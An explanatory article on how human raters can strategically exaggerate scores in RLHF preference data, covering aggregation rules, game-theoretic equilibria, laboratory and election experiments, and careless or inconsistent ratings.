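# Rating designs that limit strategic extreme ratings in preference data for AI training

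## What is a preference rating, and how does it shape an AI model?

Preference ratings are people's judgments of how good an AI system's responses are. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that pushes a model towards the kind of response people rate highly. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to problems whose goal is hard to specify. Nobody has a formula that separates a helpful answer from a poor one, for example, but people can often tell the two apart on sight. In *Preference Data*, Lambert writes that a core reason the data works so well is that judging an answer is far easier than writing a good one.

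The people who judge, called raters, therefore have some influence over how the model behaves. A rater who wants more influence can report a stronger opinion than they hold. Voting theorists have long worried about this kind of strategic exaggeration, and they have proposed several ways of collecting and combining ratings that would remove the incentive to exaggerate. How far a rater can exaggerate depends first on how developers use the ratings.

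### From the rater's screen to the trained model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described an early version of the procedure at Anthropic, the company behind Claude. A rater asks the model for help with a task, picks the more helpful and honest of two responses, and continues the conversation. For example, the rater might ask for an explanation of the tides that a child could follow. Response A compares the sea to water sloshing in a bathtub, while response B is accurate but reads like a textbook. The rater picks A, and the developer stores the message (the prompt) with A as the "chosen" response and B as the "rejected" one.

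One record has little effect, so developers collect many. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness alone. Developers use these records to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. A higher number means people should like the response more.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. No rater needs to look at any of these responses. The opinion about the bathtub therefore affects the language model indirectly, by slightly shifting the reward model, which then scores answers about tax law and poetry as well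 as tides.

Developers no longer train models on human ratings alone. They also use judgments from AI systems and, in fields such as mathematics, automatic checks of correctness. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

### The main formats

Raters can express the same opinion about the tides in several ways.

| Format | What the rater does | What the developer records |
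|---|---|---|
| Score for one response | Gives A a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 4 for A |
| Choice between two | Picks A | A over B |
| Graded preference | Marks the second of eight positions between "A much better" and "B much better" | A over B, fairly strongly |
| Thumbs up or down | Clicks thumbs up under A | A is good |

A plain choice gives only ordinal information, which is the order of the options. Scores can also give cardinal information, which is the size of the differences between them. For example, a 4 for A and a 2 for B puts the two further apart than a 4 and a 3 would. Graded preferences give some information about size, but nobody has established that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "much better".

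Graded comparison is the most common way to collect preferences, according to Lambert. The scales differ in length and in whether they allow ties. Bai and colleagues used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie. For an open dataset built at NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (*HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2024) left out the tie to stop raters from staying neutral. Their raters first scored each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose among six grades of preference, with a further option for pairs in which neither response was valid. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale that allowed ties, running from "A much better" to "B much better".

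Training usually uses comparisons between responses, and scores for single responses are now mostly supplementary information. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the continued use of pairwise comparisons to their simplicity and their easy fit with probability models of choice. Many applications also show users thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a response, and some occasionally present two responses and ask which is better. Some applications use these clicks for training, while others use them only to measure performance.

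### Two ways to fit a reward model

For comparisons, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality, the reward $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answers A and B have equal rewards, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point gap in A's favour raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point gap raises it to 88%. Training looks for rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over the whole dataset. If the untrained reward model gives the bathtub answer 0.2 and the textbook answer 0.7, the rater's choice of the bathtub answer has a probability of only 38%. The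 training step then raises the bathtub answer's reward relative to the textbook answer's. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because the formula uses only the gaps between rewards. Methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, use the same formula. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one example.

When raters give scores, developers use regression to train the reward model to predict them. Training minimises the squared error, $(r_A - s_A)^2$, where $r_A$ is the model's prediction for response A and $s_A$ is the rater's score. If the rater gave A a 4 and the model predicts 3.2, the error is 0.64. Because the model is trained to match the score itself, a rater who gives A a 5 instead of a 4 changes what the model learns, even if the order of the responses stays the same.

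Wang and colleagues could compare the two methods fairly because their raters had given both kinds of judgment on the same responses. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses, regression on helpfulness scores reached 93.0% and plain Bradley-Terry 91.5%. A Bradley-Terry variant that used the strength of preference reached 92.7%, or 93.7% when its training started from the regression model. These gaps are small, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) dropped RewardBench in their follow-up project, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, because top models had passed 95% and quirks in its answers could favour some models. Accuracy therefore gives developers no strong reason to prefer one method to the other.

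### What happens to the strength of a preference

Lambert writes that the most common practice is to reduce graded judgments of how much better one response is to "chosen" and "rejected". Bai and colleagues did this, but they discarded comparisons in which the rater had marked the weakest available preference, and gave all the others equal weight. A rater therefore gained nothing by moving from a moderate to an extreme mark, but could make a barely felt preference count by marking it one step higher. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a stricter cutoff and tested models only on "much better" judgments, because these were more consistent. When participants judged 75 pairs a second time, they favoured the same response in 74% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and in 59% of those marked "slightly better".

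Other developers feed the strength into the loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the reward gap:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In one version, the margin $m$ ranged from 3 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better", so a stronger preference pushed the model to score the two responses further apart. Meta removed the margin in Llama 3 after seeing its benefit shrink as the dataset grew. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3, so that one "much better" rating has the same effect as three copies of a "slightly better" one. The HelpSteer3 team kept this method. Another approach turns the labels into probabilities, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest, and trains the reward model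 to match them.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that all these numbers are guesses, because none of the methods contains a theory of how people use the labels. There is no clear reason, for example, to count a strong preference three times as much as a weak one rather than twice. The paper's alternative divides the range of reward gaps into one segment for each label and learns the cut points between segments from the data. On held-out comparisons, the resulting models predicted the label to within one step about 85% of the time. Learned cut points fit the scale to the way raters use it on the whole, but this method still takes each rater's label as sincere. With any of these methods, a label at the end of the scale moves the reward model further than the label next to it, so a rater can gain influence by exaggerating.

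### Where several opinions become one

Raters disagree, so at some point in the pipeline an aggregation rule has to combine their judgments into a single reward. Sometimes developers choose this rule openly, as they did for both HelpSteer datasets. Three to five raters judged most pairs on a scale from −3 to 3, with the sign showing which response they preferred. The developers kept the three ratings closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. For ratings of −3, 1, 2 and 2, they would drop the −3, the only rating that favored the other response, and the rounded average would be 2. If only three people had rated the pair, all three ratings would have counted.

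The teams also excluded a pair if the three remaining ratings differed by more than two points, and left out of training any pair whose average rounded to zero. In the first dataset, these steps raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88. Agreement rose because the developers removed conflicting ratings, since no rater changed an answer. That may be sensible when one response is plainly better and a dissenter has overlooked something, but on a contested question it removes the minority's views.

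More often, training the reward model combines the ratings by default, without anyone having decided to average them. If three of four raters choose A, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the predicted chance of choosing A is three quarters, which means a reward gap of about 1.1. If three raters score a response 2, 4 and 5, the squared error is smallest at their mean, 3.67. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) examined several well-known open projects and found that in each one, raters give graded feedback, developers reduce it to two or three values, and the training then works as if it averaged what is left.

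In many projects, only one person judges each pair of responses. The reward model then combines judgments from people who never saw the same response, based on whatever their prompts have in common. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues call this an opaque or flawed way of combining preferences. They propose adding an explicit step before training, in which a jury ranks the responses and a published rule merges the rankings.

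### Who is rating, and what they want

Most of the preference data behind the best-known models comes from paid workers. Bai and colleagues hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3-Preference through two contractors, Scale AI and Translated. These workers may want only the payment, which does not depend on how the model later behaves. A worker with that motive may rush or guess what the client wants, but has no reason to distort a score to steer the model.

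Raters can give extreme ratings without trying to influence the model. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters at Scale AI tended to give firm preferences, while those at Translated hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI had trained its raters, deliberately or not, to judge more strongly, but they add that the two groups also worked on different prompts.

Some raters have a personal stake in how the model behaves. A user will keep using the product, an activist may want the model to describe a conflict in a certain way, and a member of a minority has an interest in how the model talks about that minority. Conitzer and colleagues argue that the preferences of everyone an AI system affects should ideally count in shaping it, perhaps through representative panels or elected delegates. The further developers move in that direction, the more of their raters will have a motive to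 steer the model. Paid contractors can have this motive too, since one who doesn't care how the model explains the tides may care a great deal about what it says on abortion.

When raters care about the outcome, the rule for combining their ratings affects whether they have a reason to misreport. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting. A majority vote between two responses is strategyproof, because voting for the response one likes less can only help that response win. This holds for a single vote but may not hold when a reward model combines thousands of comparisons. Averaging scores is not strategyproof even for a single response. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a rater who thinks a response deserves a 3 out of 10 while two others each give it a 6. If the rater reports a 3, the average is 5. Reporting a 0 lowers the average to 4,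 which is closer to the score the rater thinks it deserves.

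## Why can an extreme score pay?

In the example from Conitzer and colleagues, the developer averages three scores. Two raters give a 6, and the third rater's honest score is 3. Reporting a 0 instead lowers the mean from 5 to 4, which is closer to the 3 this rater wants. The rater would report −3 if the scale allowed it, because that would bring the mean to 3.

### Pulling an average

The same reasoning works for any number of raters. Suppose $n$ people rate a response, one of them wants the mean to be $t$, and the others' scores add up to $S$. If that rater reports $b$, the mean is $(S+b)/n$, which equals $t$ when $b = nt - S$. On a scale from 0 to 10, the best report is therefore

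$$b = \min(\max(nt - S,\ 0),\ 10)$$

In the example, $nt - S$ is $3 \times 3 - 12 = -3$, which is raised to 0, the lowest score on the scale. LeGrand and Cytron derived this rule in *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity* with sites such as Amazon and eBay in mind, where customers can see earlier ratings before adding their own. They illustrated it with five critics' scores for the 1983 film *Videodrome*, which were 40, 70, 80, 80 and 88 out of 100, for a mean of 71.6. If the critic who gave 88 wanted the mean to be 88, that critic's best report would be 100, which would raise the mean to 74.

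The best report isn't always extreme. If the two other raters had each given a 4, the rater who wants a 3 would do best to report a 1, which brings the mean to 3. If their scores had averaged exactly 3, an honest 3 would be best. Such cases become rare as the group grows. With 100 raters, someone who wants a mean of 3 should report 0 or 10 unless the other 99 scores average between about 2.93 and 3.03. Exaggerating also gains the rater less in a large group, because changing one score from 3 to 0 lowers the mean of 100 scores by only 0.03.

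### What happens when everyone exaggerates

The mean is now 4, so the two raters who wanted a 6 have a reason to raise their scores. If one of them moves first, the formula gives $18 - 6 = 12$, but the scale stops at 10, so that rater gives a 10 and the mean rises to 5.3. The other can then bring the mean to 6 by giving $18 - 10 = 8$. The rater who gave a 0 wants a lower mean but can't score any lower. Nobody can now do better by changing only their own score, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

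Reports of 0, 9 and 9 are also an equilibrium, and so is any combination in which the last two scores add up to 18. The mean is 6 in all of them. LeGrand and Cytron proved that every set of targets has at least one equilibrium, and that all equilibria for the same set have the same mean.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *The Battling Influencers Game*, studied the same kind of contest among people who supply training data to an AI system. Each person wants a weighted average of everyone's reports to land near their own target. Wu and colleagues proved that if all the targets differ, at most one person stops short of the limit in equilibrium, and if someone does, the average equals their target. Two people with different targets cannot both be satisfied with the same average, and anyone who is dissatisfied and can still move the average toward their target will do so. In the 0, 9, 9 equilibrium,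 two raters could stop short of 10 only because both wanted a 6. If one of them had wanted a 7, the equilibrium reports would be 0, 8 and 10. The rater who wanted a 6 would still get it, but would have to report an 8.

### Why the scores suffer more than the mean

Honest scores of 3, 6 and 6 have a mean of 5, while the equilibrium scores of 0, 9 and 9 have a mean of 6. Every score moves by three points, but the mean moves by only one because the first rater's decrease offsets one of the other two raters' increases.

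Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, calculated how far strategic scores can move the mean in a large group. In equilibrium, nearly everyone reports 0 or 10, so the mean depends on how many raters report each score. For example, if 60% of raters want more than 6, they report 10, the other 40% report 0, and the mean is 6. If the honest mean is 5, the equilibrium mean must lie between about 2.9 and 7.1. The largest possible shift from any honest mean is 2.5 points, and it occurs when opinion leans to one side. If half the raters want a 0 and half want a 5, the honest mean is 2.5 but the equilibrium mean is 5.

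The mean shifts toward the side with more room to exaggerate. When the honest mean is low, raters who want a lower score are already close to 0, while those who want a higher one can raise their ratings a long way. The mean rose in the example because the first rater could drop by only three points, while the others could rise by four each. Exaggerations cancel only when raters exaggerate in both directions. When one rater exaggerated and the others stayed honest, the mean moved in that rater's favour.

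A one-point error in the mean may not matter much if the developer uses the mean once and discards the scores. But developers often keep individual scores and reuse them, and here each of those is off by three points. The standard deviation of 0, 9 and 9 is three times that of 3, 6 and 6, so a mild disagreement looks like a strong one. A filter that removes responses on which raters conflict, like the one used for the HelpSteer datasets, might remove this response. If the developer later wanted a model for people like the second and third raters, the average of their scores would be 9, although both thought the response deserved a 6.

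How much someone exaggerates also depends on who else is in the group. Someone who wants a 6 reports 9 in this group, but would report 6 alongside two people who also wanted a 6. The same opinion can therefore be recorded as a 6 in one group and a 9 in another, and a reward model trained to predict the scores would fit the difference as if it reflected a difference in opinion.

### Choosing the response with the highest total

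A rater may care only about which response wins. A developer might add up raters' scores for several responses to a prompt and train the model on the one with the highest total. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, since it makes the responses with the highest rewards more likely. A rater's scores then matter only if they are pivotal, meaning they change which response wins.

Voting theorists often assume that a voter's chance of changing the winner is proportional to the gap between the voter's scores for two options, which is plausible when many people vote. If a rater scores response A ten points above response B, A can overcome a deficit of up to ten points. If each possible deficit is about equally likely, a ten-point gap is ten times as likely to change the winner as a one-point gap.

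Let $u_i$ be how much the rater values response $i$ and $b_i$ the score they give it. For each pair of responses, $p_{ij}$ is the chance that one extra point of difference decides between them. The rater's expected gain from the whole set of scores is

$$\sum_{i<j} p_{ij}\,(b_i - b_j)(u_i - u_j)$$

This expression is linear in every score, so each extra point for a response changes the expected gain by the same amount, however many points the response already has. The best score is therefore 10 if extra points raise the expected gain and 0 if they lower it.

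Suppose a rater values four responses at 10, 7, 4 and 0, and thinks every pair has the same chance $p$ of being in a close contest. An extra point for a response is then worth $4p$ times the difference between its value and the average of the four values, 5.25.

| Response | Value to the rater | Worth of each extra point | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $19p$ | 10 |
| B | 7 | $7p$ | 10 |
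| C | 4 | $-5p$ | 0 |
| D | 0 | $-21p$ | 0 |

Honest scores of 10, 7, 4 and 0 have an expected gain of $219p$, while scores of 10, 10, 0 and 0 have an expected gain of $260p$, about 19% more. The rater never places a worse response above a better one, but scores A and B the same, and C and D the same, to make the gap between the good pair and the bad pair as large as possible.

The rater's best scores change if some contests look closer than others. If the rater expects A and B to be the front-runners, B should get a 0, even though the rater likes it nearly as much as A. If the rater expects C and D to be the front-runners, C should get a 10 because D is worse. A developer who sees a 10 for C cannot tell whether the rater liked it or only wanted it to beat D.

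When everyone uses only the ends of the scale, score voting becomes approval voting, in which people mark each option as acceptable or not. *Preference Intensity Representation* examines when strategic voting makes two rules that add up points equivalent. It calls a ballot extremal if no mixture of other ballots can reproduce it, leaving aside ballots that treat every option alike. A score of 7 out of 10, for example, has the same expected effect as a lottery with a 70% chance of a 10 and a 30% chance of a 0, so it can't do better than the better of those two scores. The paper proves that two rules with the same extremal ballots, up to a change of scale, are strategically equivalent in large elections. Score voting and approval voting meet this condition however many points the scale has, so a finer scale adds nothing if voters are strategic.

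The equivalence can fail in small groups, where the chance of being pivotal may jump from one point to the next. The paper's example has seven voters, three options and a scale from 0 to 2, with ties broken at random. One voter values option Y at 6, Z at 1 and X at 0, and gives Y the full 2 points. Including those 2 points, Y has a total of 4, 5 or 6 with equal chances. X has 6 points, and Z has 5 before this voter scores it. If the voter gives Z 2 points, Z wins, which is worth 1 to the voter. If the voter gives Z nothing, X wins two times in three and ties with Y otherwise, which is also worth 1 on average. If the voter gives Z 1 point, X and Z tie, and one time in three Y ties with them too. This is worth about 1.11 on average, so the middle score is best.

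Small groups of raters are common in AI training. If a group as small as those behind the HelpSteer datasets chose a winner for each prompt, a moderate score could sometimes be a rater's best strategy. But a reward model combines ratings from thousands of prompts, so the large-election result is probably the better guide.

### Why pairwise comparisons don't remove the incentive

Raters who are asked only which of two responses is better can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it, but they can if the format lets them report a degree of certainty. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) considers a format in which people report probabilities, and warns that those who know how the developer combines the reports may misreport to pull the model towards their own view. For example, someone who is 70% in favour of A could report 100%.

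A rater who can only pick the better of two answers can still exaggerate by favoring one kind of answer too consistently across many pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference. Suppose a rater slightly prefers answers with bullet points and would honestly choose them in 60% of otherwise similar pairs, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4. If the rater chooses them 95% of the time instead, the gap rises to about 2.9. No single choice looks dishonest, because the rater really does prefer bullet points.

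Wu and colleagues simulated this kind of exaggeration. They placed responses on a line and gave two artificial raters preferred positions of −0.1 and 0.3. Each rater labelled 10,000 pairs, usually choosing the response closer to their preferred position, and a standard fitting method then estimated a single position from both raters' labels. With honest labels, the estimate was 0.103, about halfway between the two preferred positions. The raters then took turns relabelling their pairs as if they held a different position, anywhere from −1 to 1.

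The first rater claimed a position of −0.536, which brought the estimate to −0.101, almost exactly where that rater wanted it. The second then claimed the limit of 1 and pulled the estimate back to 0.209. The first moved to −1, which lowered the estimate to 0.024, and neither could do better by changing position again. The gap between their claimed positions had grown from 0.4 to 2, while the estimate had moved by only 0.08. As with numerical scores, exaggeration distorted the individual data far more than the result. The simulation used no real people or language models, but it shows that raters can still exaggerate their opinions when the labels have no scale.

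Raters can also misreport comparisons that don't involve their favourite response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard preference learning implicitly combines different people's preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives raters an incentive to misreport. A response's Borda score is the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all voters, so how B does against C affects whether B finishes ahead of a rater's favourite, A.

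Suppose five raters compare every pair among A, B and C. Three prefer B to A and A to C, and the other two prefer A to B and B to C.

| | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five raters are honest | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| The two who prefer A choose C over B | 7 | 6 | 2 |

B wins if everyone is honest. If the two raters who prefer A falsely choose C over B, A wins instead. This changes only two of the fifteen labels, neither of which involves A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the altered labels gives A a reward about 0.3 higher than B's, although three of the five raters chose B over A. The two raters could not directly exaggerate how much they preferred A to B, so they lowered B's reward by misreporting their preference between B and C.

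The textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes a similar link for DPO, which trains the language model directly on comparisons. Under ideal conditions, DPO favours responses according to how often they would beat a random response from the model's starting version. According to the chapter, this link may not hold exactly in practice, because developers may show some kinds of response more often than others, different raters may judge different pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model may not fit people's choices. These conditions also limit what a strategic rater can do; for example, someone who sees only A against B cannot rank B below C.

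A reward model gives raters another way to gain from exaggerating, because it generalises from the features that responses share. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters whose preferences are weighted sums of such features and who give only pairwise labels. They proved that, for one existing training method, a single strategic rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole. In their example, one rater strongly disagrees with all the others and overstates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose, for illustration, that the answers this rater likes tend to open with a greeting, and everyone else is indifferent to greetings. The rater could choose the greeting every time, and nobody else's labels would consistently push the other way. The paper's example is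 a worst case built for a proof, so it is weak evidence of how much damage a strategic rater would do in an ordinary dataset.

### When a rater has a reason to exaggerate

To gain from exaggerating, a rater needs a stake in the result, a rule they can exploit with an extreme rating and, usually, a rough guess about how the others will rate.

A rater can have a reason to exaggerate even when the effect is small, because clicking 0 takes no more effort than clicking 3. On a ten-point scale, for example, one rater among 100 can move the mean by at most a tenth of a point.

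The same report can succeed under one rule for combining scores and fail under another. In the first example, reporting 0 lowers the mean but leaves the median, the middle of the three scores, at 6. Conitzer and colleagues point out that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to misreport, although this result does not apply to a choice between two options.

Exaggerating can backfire when a rater misjudges how the others will score. Suppose the rater who wants a 3 expects two 6s and reports a 0, but the others actually give a 2 and a 3. The mean is then 1.7, whereas an honest 3 would have made it 2.7. The best report would have been a 4, above the rater's own opinion. Raters who cannot see one another's scores run this risk on every item.

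Wu and colleagues also analysed people who want to push the result as far as possible in one direction, and found that the most extreme report is best for them whatever the others do. An activist who wants the model to be as critical of a company as possible can therefore give the most extreme rating without guessing how others will rate, while someone who wants it to be moderately critical has to guess how critical the others will be.

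Guessing may also get easier with experience. In the version of the game where people do have a target, Wu and colleagues showed that players can reach the equilibrium by taking turns responding to one another's latest reports, without learning what the others really want. Conitzer and colleagues accept that voters who know little about the other votes or the rule may have less reason to misreport, but they warn against relying on this because developers often cannot guarantee that raters will stay ignorant.

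## Do raters really exaggerate, and how can one tell?

A researcher has to know a rater's honest score to recognise an exaggerated one. Laboratory experiments solve this by giving each participant a target and paying them more the closer the group's result comes to it. Any report that differs from the target is then a misreport.

### When pay depends on the result

Louis, Núñez and Xefteris ran an experiment of this kind with 135 students at the University of Cyprus (*Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, 2019). In each of up to 80 rounds, participants formed new groups of five, received different targets between 1 and 100, and each submitted a number. For a third of the participants, the group's result was the mean of the five numbers. For another third it was the median, and for the rest it was the mean after dropping the highest and lowest numbers. Each participant earned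 100 points minus the distance between the result and their own target. Everyone knew the other members' targets and could watch their numbers change during the round.

When the reports were averaged, most were at one end of the scale. Dropping the highest and lowest reports didn't change that, but using the median did. The table shows the average distance between a participant's report and their target.

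| Position of the participant's target in the group | Mean | Mean without highest and lowest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Second or fourth | 22.5 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| Lowest or highest | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |
| All participants | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |

Participants with the middle target almost stopped misreporting when the result was the median of the reports instead of the mean. Those with the lowest or highest target misreported about as much under either rule. They had little reason to be honest, because any report on their own side of the median usually leaves the result unchanged.

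Not everyone behaved as the theory predicts. Under the two averaging rules, Louis and colleagues found that the group's result was roughly a mixture of the equilibrium prediction (weighted 77%) and the result of honest reports (weighted 23%).

People exaggerate less successfully when the best strategy is harder to work out. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, asked 120 participants in Karlsruhe, in groups of five, to divide 100 units of money among three public projects. Each participant was assigned an ideal division. Half the groups used the mean of the five proposals, and the other half used the median amount for each project, scaled so the amounts added to 100. Participants played five rounds knowing only their own ideal, then three rounds knowing everyone's.

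Under the mean rule, 6% of proposals were honest, compared with 19% under the median rule. About 36% of proposals under the mean rule exactly matched the equilibrium strategy. In 18 of the 20 roles, that strategy was to give all the money to one project. In one of the other two roles, it was to split the money evenly between two projects, and in the other, it was to make an honest proposal.

Participants quickly learned to exaggerate. Under the mean rule, the share of honest proposals fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, excluding the one role in which honesty was the equilibrium strategy, although participants still knew only their own ideal and the group's past results. About 47% of proposals after the first round were the best reply to the others' proposals in the previous round. Honest proposals were rarer still once participants knew the others' ideals, but those rounds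 always came later, so practice may explain part of the change.

In one of the four sets of ideals, the equilibrium required two of the five participants to give everything to a project other than their favourite, and only 11% of proposals for that set matched it. People readily push further in the direction they already favour, but few find a strategy that requires them to back something else. The results under the mean fit those of an earlier experiment on choosing the quantity of a public good, *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011).

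The median rule reduced misreporting, but four in five proposals under it were still dishonest. Participants often misreported because they could not change the result and so lost nothing by it. Some told Puppe and Rollmann that they had tried to irritate the others.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, raters of AI responses usually can't see one another's scores, and their pay doesn't depend on how the model turns out. Raters would also have to lie to exaggerate, because they are asked how good a response is. The participants were only choosing a number to submit. Many people dislike lying even when it pays. In experiments on lying with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, people gave up about three quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. The laboratory results show that people can learn to exaggerate, but they probably overstate how often raters do.

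### How voters use a scale

French voters exaggerated much less when they graded real candidates. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) describes an experiment at two polling stations in Hérouville-Saint-Clair during the 2017 presidential election. The researchers invited people to vote a second time, under an experimental rule that the candidate with the most points would win. The 661 participants graded eleven candidates on a randomly assigned scale of 0 to 3 or 0 to 5.

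A voter who wants as much influence as possible should normally use only the ends of the scale, but just 11.7% of participants did so on the shorter scale and 4.5% on the longer one. Strategy matters most for candidates who might win, but even among the five major candidates the shares were 18% and 8.7%. Many participants gave up influence by not using the whole scale, mostly because they gave nobody the top grade. This was true of 16% on the shorter scale and 35% on the longer one.

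*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) found similar restraint in the 2012 election on a scale from 0 to 20, which French schools use for marking. In the study, 2,340 voters took part at five polling stations, two of which used this scale. On it, 2.9% of the grades were 20s. With ten candidates on the ballot, that is about three 20s for every ten voters, so at least seven voters in ten gave nobody the top grade. Zeros made up 42% of the grades, but this includes candidates whom voters left blank.

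These ballots elected nobody, so participants had no material reason to exaggerate, although the researchers in 2012 asked people to treat the experiment like a real vote. Baujard and colleagues expected more strategic voting if France adopted such a rule, because parties and the media would discuss how to use it. The participants were also volunteers, who may have been unusually interested in expressing their views.

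The 2017 grades also show why an extreme score is weak evidence of strategy. Participants separately marked which candidates they approved of. On the shorter scale, only 7% of those who did not approve of Marine Le Pen gave her a middle grade, while 40% of those who did not approve of Emmanuel Macron gave him one. Both had a real chance of winning, so strategic opponents of either had a reason to give a 0, and a general habit of using the ends of the scale would also have affected both. The simplest explanation is that Le Pen's opponents disliked her more strongly than Macron's opponents disliked him.

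### Other explanations for an extreme score

Extreme ratings can therefore come from strong honest opinions rather than strategy. They can also come from extreme response style, a habit of using the ends of a scale whatever the subject. A rater with this habit might give one explanation of the tides a 10 and a slightly worse one a 0, without caring how the model explains tides. Such habits may explain part of the difference between the two contractors' raters in HelpSteer3-Preference. Some people have the opposite habit and avoid the ends, which may be why so many French voters gave no top grade.

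Some extreme scores are careless. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, studied this problem for chatbot users, who are occasionally asked to choose between two responses but have no obligation to read them. Their method takes the two responses from different models, A and B, one of which is known to be better on average. If a fully attentive user would pick A with probability $p$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

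$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

Suppose $p$ is 70%. A fully attentive user ($\eta = 1$) picks A 70% of the time, a user with $\eta = 0.5$ picks it 60% of the time, and a user who clicks at random ($\eta = 0$) picks it 50% of the time. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from their past choices and keeps only the labels from attentive users.

This model accounts for careless raters but not strategic ones. The method would rate a user who always picked A to promote its style as highly attentive, while a user who always picked B for the same reason would seem to be clicking at random. An attentive user whose tastes differed from most people's would also seem to be clicking at random, because Cai and Li assume in their analysis that A's average chance of winning is the same for every user.

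Public leaderboards, which rank models by visitors' votes, create a clearer motive for misreporting. A developer gains if its model rises in the ranking, and the model's fans may gain too. If they can recognise the model's responses, they can vote for it regardless of quality. A high win rate among these voters would not by itself be evidence of that motive, because people who honestly prefer the model would vote the same way.

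Finally, people may answer without already having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common in preference data, especially on questions of value. They searched two datasets for raters who had scored the same or very similar material more than once. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

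In PRISM, the same rater's scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these pairs in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They attributed 25 to raters having no real opinion. For example, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They attributed another 14 to opinions made up on the spot. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

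The researchers chose these 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the cases don't represent ratings in general. The labels are also interpretations, since a rater who gives "Hello" a 10 and then a 100 may have no opinion or may be clicking carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content.

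PluriHarms compared raters' harm scores for prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of these comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a 100 and a reworded version a 0. Both scores are extreme, but they can't both reflect a stable opinion or a consistent attempt to steer the model.

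Ghafouri and colleagues then filtered out the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms, which changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the other half. In their abstract, they present this figure as the effect of filtering, but in their analysis it is the gap between the two halves. If both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

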